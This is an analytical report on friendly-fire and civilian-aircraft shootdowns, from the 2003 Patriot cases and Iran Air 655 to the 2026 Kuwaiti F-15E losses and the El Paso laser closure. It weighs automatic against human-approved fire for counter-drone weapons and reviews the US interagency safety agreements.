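On March 2, 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the US war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and reports that all six aviators ejected safely. Because an ally shot down the aircraft, the incident is not a test of US weapons or policy.

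The shots probably came from a crewed fighter, although that wording could suggest a ground battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles. These are early accounts from unnamed sources, and Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti jets while it investigated.

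### Whether automation or people caused the shootdowns

| Case | What the shooter believed | Mode | IFF | Time to decide | Who fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Unclear | No reply, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | About a minute, or under 10 seconds | Patriot crew |
| F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Enemy missile battery | Pilot fired; Patriot's mode unclear | Unclear | Unclear | US pilot |
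| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Automatic | Unclear | Unclear | Patriot system, after an order to ready the launchers |
| Gettysburg and US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Cruise missile | Unclear, but the captain decided | Faulty aboard the ship | One to two minutes | Ship's crew |
| Kuwait and US F-15Es, 2026 | Unclear | Probably a pilot's decision | Unclear | Unclear | Kuwaiti pilot, by early reports |

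White's death is the best evidence that automation causes friendly fire. The computer reported a missile, and because the system was in automatic mode, an order to prepare resulted in a launch. If the system had needed separate approval to fire, the director would have had another chance to look at the track. Automation also contributed to the Tornado's loss, because the computer's criteria were too broad.

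But people chose those criteria, left the Mode 1 codes unloaded and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment. People on the Gettysburg didn't report a fault they knew about. In Kuwait, if the early reports are right, a pilot made the mistake and no automatic weapon was involved. People who blame human error can therefore point to failures in almost every case, though many of those failures happened long before anyone had a minute to decide whether to fire.

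The British board concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. Correct identification would probably have saved the jet that the Gettysburg hit. A person was already involved in both decisions, so adding human approval would have changed little without better information. A separate firing decision might have been enough to save White's jet.

The inquiries can't show whether automatic or manual fire is safer overall. Investigators study accidents, and nobody has published a count of the friendly aircraft that were spared because an operator overruled a computer or because a computer correctly identified them. Five cases are also too few to compare the two modes. The inquiries do show that human approval is a weak safeguard when the person relies on the same faulty information as the machine.

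### How much of this applies to counter-drone weapons

Rare alerts are also a problem for counter-drone crews. Each of the brigade's bases in Iraq and Syria faced a drone only about once every eight days. Its crews had more practice than most Patriot crews in 2003, but most of their shifts still passed without a drone. Counter-drone operators from other branches may also know less about identifying aircraft than Patriot crews, who were air defense specialists, so the lessons about training probably apply even more strongly to these operators.

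The shootdown of White's jet is directly relevant to automatic guns. An officer who hears a drone alarm may want the gun ready but not firing. If the gun is in automatic mode, taking it off standby could also let it fire. Crews should test that sequence before an attack, with the weapon disabled, and the console should show clearly whether the next action will permit firing.

The evidence on IFF applies less well to drones. A reliable transponder could have protected the Tornado, but many small drones have none. Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9, a large surveillance drone. Fixing the transponders on jets would do little to prevent mistakes like that one, let alone mistakes involving quadcopters.

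Range also affects the risk to friendly aircraft. Patriot and the SM-2 can hit aircraft many miles away, while the land-based Phalanx gun reaches only about a kilometer, so it threatens fewer friendly aircraft and commanders can more easily keep its airspace clear. But the aircraft that come within its range are often helicopters coming in to land, which can look like attacking drones on radar.

Drone attacks also put more friendly aircraft in the sky. The Navy sent up jets to stop the Houthis' drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew lost track of which jets had returned. A base that launches helicopters or interceptor drones during an attack could confuse its own gunners in the same way. Before commanders allow automatic fire, they need a reliable count of what they have sent up and what has landed.

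## Risks to civilian aircraft and people on the ground

A commander can count the military aircraft that have taken off and landed, but doesn't control the airliners and private planes that pass nearby. Counter-drone forces can mistake one of these planes for a drone. They can also fire at a real drone and hit something behind it, or bring debris down on people below.

### What a person's approval can prevent

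Human approval helps most against mistaken identity, provided the operator has information the computer lacks, such as that a flight is due. But people misidentify aircraft too. In late 2024, residents of New Jersey and nearby states reported mysterious drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, which produced about 100 leads, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026). Officials concluded that people had seen some lawful drones and had mistaken planes, helicopters and stars for others. A trained crew with radar should do much better than these residents.

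An operator is less likely to prevent a shot from hitting something beyond the drone. Suppose a laser beside a runway fires at a drone two kilometers away and 100 meters up. The beam climbs at just under three degrees, close to the normal angle of an airliner's landing descent. Twenty kilometers out, the beam and an arriving airliner would both be about 1,000 meters up. An operator watching the drone through a narrow camera view could identify it correctly and never see the airliner. Software that compares the line of fire with aircraft positions is better suited to detecting this danger.

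Gunfire is a danger at shorter distances. The land-based Phalanx fires self-destructing shells, but ordinary rifle bullets can land a couple of miles away. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 has sent computerized rifle sights to the southern border as part of a $20 million package, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

A crew can sometimes wait until a drone is over open ground before shooting, but the wreckage can travel a long way. Without air resistance, a Shahed-136 disabled at 1,000 meters would fall for 14 seconds and travel about 730 meters forward, perhaps with a live warhead. Planners can protect people on the ground more reliably by choosing the weapon's position and permitted directions of fire before an attack.

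### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force, and was climbing on its normal route to Dubai. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

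The ship's Aegis system had tracked the flight correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the recorded data showed the plane climbing throughout and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported that it was descending, and one linked it to a military code he had picked up, which may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

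The case is strong evidence that a person can approve a disastrous shot even when the computer has the right information. It doesn't show that automatic fire would have spared the airliner. An automatic system would have held fire if its rules required a target to be descending, but it might have fired if they covered any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas.

The Vincennes's equipment contributed to the mistake. The large displays didn't show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether the plane was climbing. The crew also couldn't follow civilian air traffic control conversations, and the airliner didn't answer warnings on the distress frequencies. Yet the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. A better display and a link to air traffic control might have helped the Vincennes crew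 reach the same conclusion.

### The Azerbaijan Airlines crash

On December 25, 2024, something struck an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 twice in quick succession as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Kazakhstan's preliminary report attributed the crash to "external objects" and described damage typical of a missile strike, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025).

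In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that Russian air defenses had been responding to Ukrainian drones and that two missiles had exploded near the plane. He also mentioned technical faults in the air defense system. In April 2026, the two governments' *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace and announced a settlement that included compensation.

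The statement doesn't specify whether "unintended operation" means that a weapon fired by itself, that a crew fired at the wrong target, or that a missile aimed at a drone homed in on the airliner instead. Report.az's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* identifies the weapon as a Pantsir-S, a short-range system that can operate automatically. As with the Phalanx, that capability doesn't establish which mode the crew used.

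Kazakh investigators may eventually settle this. They had collected the main expert findings by March 2026, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*. Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026) reported that the investigation was still open in May, and the investigators do not appear to have published a final report by early December. The crash is strong evidence that drone defense can kill airline passengers, but for now it provides almost no evidence about automatic fire.

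It also suggests that a crew jamming and shooting at the same time may lose the information it needs to recognize an airliner and hold fire. Report.az writes that electronic warfare disrupted the plane's communications and made it disappear from radar. Airliners broadcast a position that they usually get from satellite navigation, so jamming meant for drones can make that position wrong or unavailable.

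Closing the airspace before the plane arrived would have protected it whether a person or a computer fired. Trend reported in December 2025 that investigators were still waiting for an analysis of how people had assessed the risks of flying near conflict zones.

### The El Paso closure

On February 11, 2026, the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso, Texas, but reopened it within hours. People familiar with the events told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had let CBP, the border agency, use an anti-drone laser earlier that week, which led to the closure (Texas Tribune, 2026). The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks on February 20, but the Army went ahead without FAA approval, according to officials cited by DW.

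Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a drone flown by a Mexican cartel and said the government had neutralized the threat. According to Michigan Public (2026), a US official told NPR that CBP had shot down an object it believed was a cartel drone but that now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon. The balloon account is plausible, since several outlets reported it, but it rests on unnamed officials. It is less certain that the laser hit anything, since Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) describes the first shot as having missed.

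None of these accounts describes the laser as firing by itself. If the target was a balloon, the people using the laser misidentified it. The FAA closed the airspace before it had finished assessing the laser's risks, which kept aircraft away from the weapon but also stranded travelers. It closed more airspace later that month, after soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock. According to the Associated Press, the military must formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace, but a notice sent after a shot doesn't protect aircraft that were in the line of fire.

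In March, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to jointly investigate both incidents (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration’s Failures*, 2026).

### What the laser agreement rests on

The agencies tested the Army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on March 7 and 8. Testers flew aircraft behind simulated enemy drones to show that the system would block a shot when it detected ADS-B, the radio signal that airliners use to broadcast their position. The laser also shut off unexpectedly while tracking a target. According to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026), this happened because an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles beyond the laser's reach, had come within one degree of its aim.

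One degree is about 870 meters wide at 50 kilometers. An airliner crossing that width at 250 mph would keep the laser off for roughly eight seconds. In that time, a quadcopter flying at 40 mph would cover about 140 meters. A base could usually accept that delay for one airliner, but a steady line of arrivals behind the drone could keep the laser off for much longer.

Testers also fired at a Boeing 767 fuselage from the laser's maximum effective range for up to eight seconds, and a task force spokesperson said the beam caused no structural damage. This is useful evidence about the risk to an airliner if a beam continues past a drone. But the beam may do more damage at shorter range, and testers can't learn from a bare fuselage how it would affect a pilot's eyes. The laser is invisible, so a pilot might not know to look away. Army Technology reports that the test informed an analysis of eye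 safety, but the government has not released the results.

On April 10, the FAA (2026) and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement, concluding that counter-drone lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft." According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026), the task force declined to provide the agreement's text but said it would apply the same framework to any counter-drone system used in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) interprets the agreement as allowing pre-approved use under set conditions, which would reduce the need for emergency airspace closures.

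Pre-approval of this kind may let a crew fire without first calling the FAA, but it doesn't authorize the laser to fire without its operator. *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), by the manufacturer AV, describes automation that can only stop a shot a person has ordered. After the operator presses the fire button, software checks that the laser is locked onto its target and pointing away from protected zones. If any check fails, the laser doesn't fire. The command system can also block the shot, using radar and aircraft transponders.

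AV says its team has engaged more than a thousand drones in tests without an incident. Even if each engagement were an independent trial, that record would be consistent with an incident rate as high as one in 330 engagements. The number of tests with other aircraft nearby also matters, but the company doesn't specify it.

### Where the safeguards can fail

| Safeguard | What it protects | When it can fail |
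|---|---|---|
| No-fire sector | Any aircraft inside it, identified or not | An aircraft leaves the sector, or its settings are out of date |
| Automatic hold | Aircraft that the system detects | An aircraft sends no signal and radar misses it, or the data arrive late |
| Call to air traffic control | Flights that controllers know about | The crew has no time to call |
| Closed airspace | Pilots who receive and obey the order | A pilot strays in, or an agency flies unannounced |

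Not all aircraft broadcast ADS-B. Some light aircraft and gliders don't have to carry it, and military aircraft may turn it off. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in January 2025 was not broadcasting it. Most small drones don't use it either, so a hold on firing based on that signal alone would not have saved the CBP drone.

Engineers also have to decide whether the weapon should stop when it loses its air-traffic data. This raises the same jamming problem as when an interceptor loses its link. Stopping is the better choice at a US base in peacetime, but a commander under missile attack might reasonably decide otherwise, particularly if no civilian flights are nearby.

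A hold on firing that works for a laser may not work for an interceptor, because a laser can switch off in a fraction of a second. If an interceptor takes 64 seconds to fly five kilometers, an airliner at 250 mph travels more than seven kilometers in that time. The interceptor's software would have to predict where aircraft will be throughout the interceptor's flight, and the interceptor would need a reliable way to break off.

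### The five-department agreement of November 2026

On November 9, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone equipment, but they have not yet published it. According to Vincent, the FAA will assess the safety risks of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce them and share data on unsafe conditions. If the FAA wants more protection, it can take its own measures, such as restricting the airspace.

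The announcement describes no FAA power to veto a weapon. If the FAA objects and the other department goes ahead, the FAA can still close the airspace to civilian aircraft, as it did at El Paso. The agreement should make sudden closures less likely because the agencies are supposed to discuss the risks earlier. They will also work with the Federal Communications Commission while developing systems, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). That could help prevent interference like the false collision alerts near Reagan National.

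But the announcement doesn't cover who approves each shot. C4ISRNET found that the April laser agreement was also unclear about who has the final say when the military, CBP and the FAA all have authority. Two agencies could therefore dispute whether to fire a laser even if both consider it safe.

The rules for state and local police are more explicit. Operators must be aware of authorized aircraft nearby before acting against a drone, and must notify air traffic control when they activate a system, according to Morgan Lewis' *Preparing for the Next Megaevent* (2026).

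### Whether automatic fire is possible near civil traffic

None of these published rules expressly forbids automatic fire near civilian aircraft, but in practice they nearly rule it out for guns and explosive interceptors while the airspace is open. The FAA would have to assess the danger from misidentification, missed shots and debris, and could close the airspace if it was not satisfied. According to C4ISRNET, interceptors and electronic warfare are too risky for regular domestic use even without automatic fire.

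An automatic laser is easier to imagine, perhaps over an empty stretch of the border that the FAA has closed for the night. But the published safety case describes an operator who orders the shot and software that can refuse it. If the laser fired by itself, no operator could hold fire when the software failed to recognize an aircraft. Officials should treat automatic firing as a new use and reassess its safety. Automatic jamming has the clearest exemption from senior Pentagon review, but it would still need testing for interference with aircraft navigation and communications.

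Commanders can't count on clearing civilian aircraft from the area once an attack begins. An airliner flying at 250 mph needs almost five minutes to travel 20 miles, while a quadcopter launched a mile from the base arrives in 90 seconds. A base beside a busy airport would therefore need to require human approval for most shots. It could allow automatic fire only in small sectors that it had agreed on with the FAA beforehand, pointing away from flight paths and over open ground.
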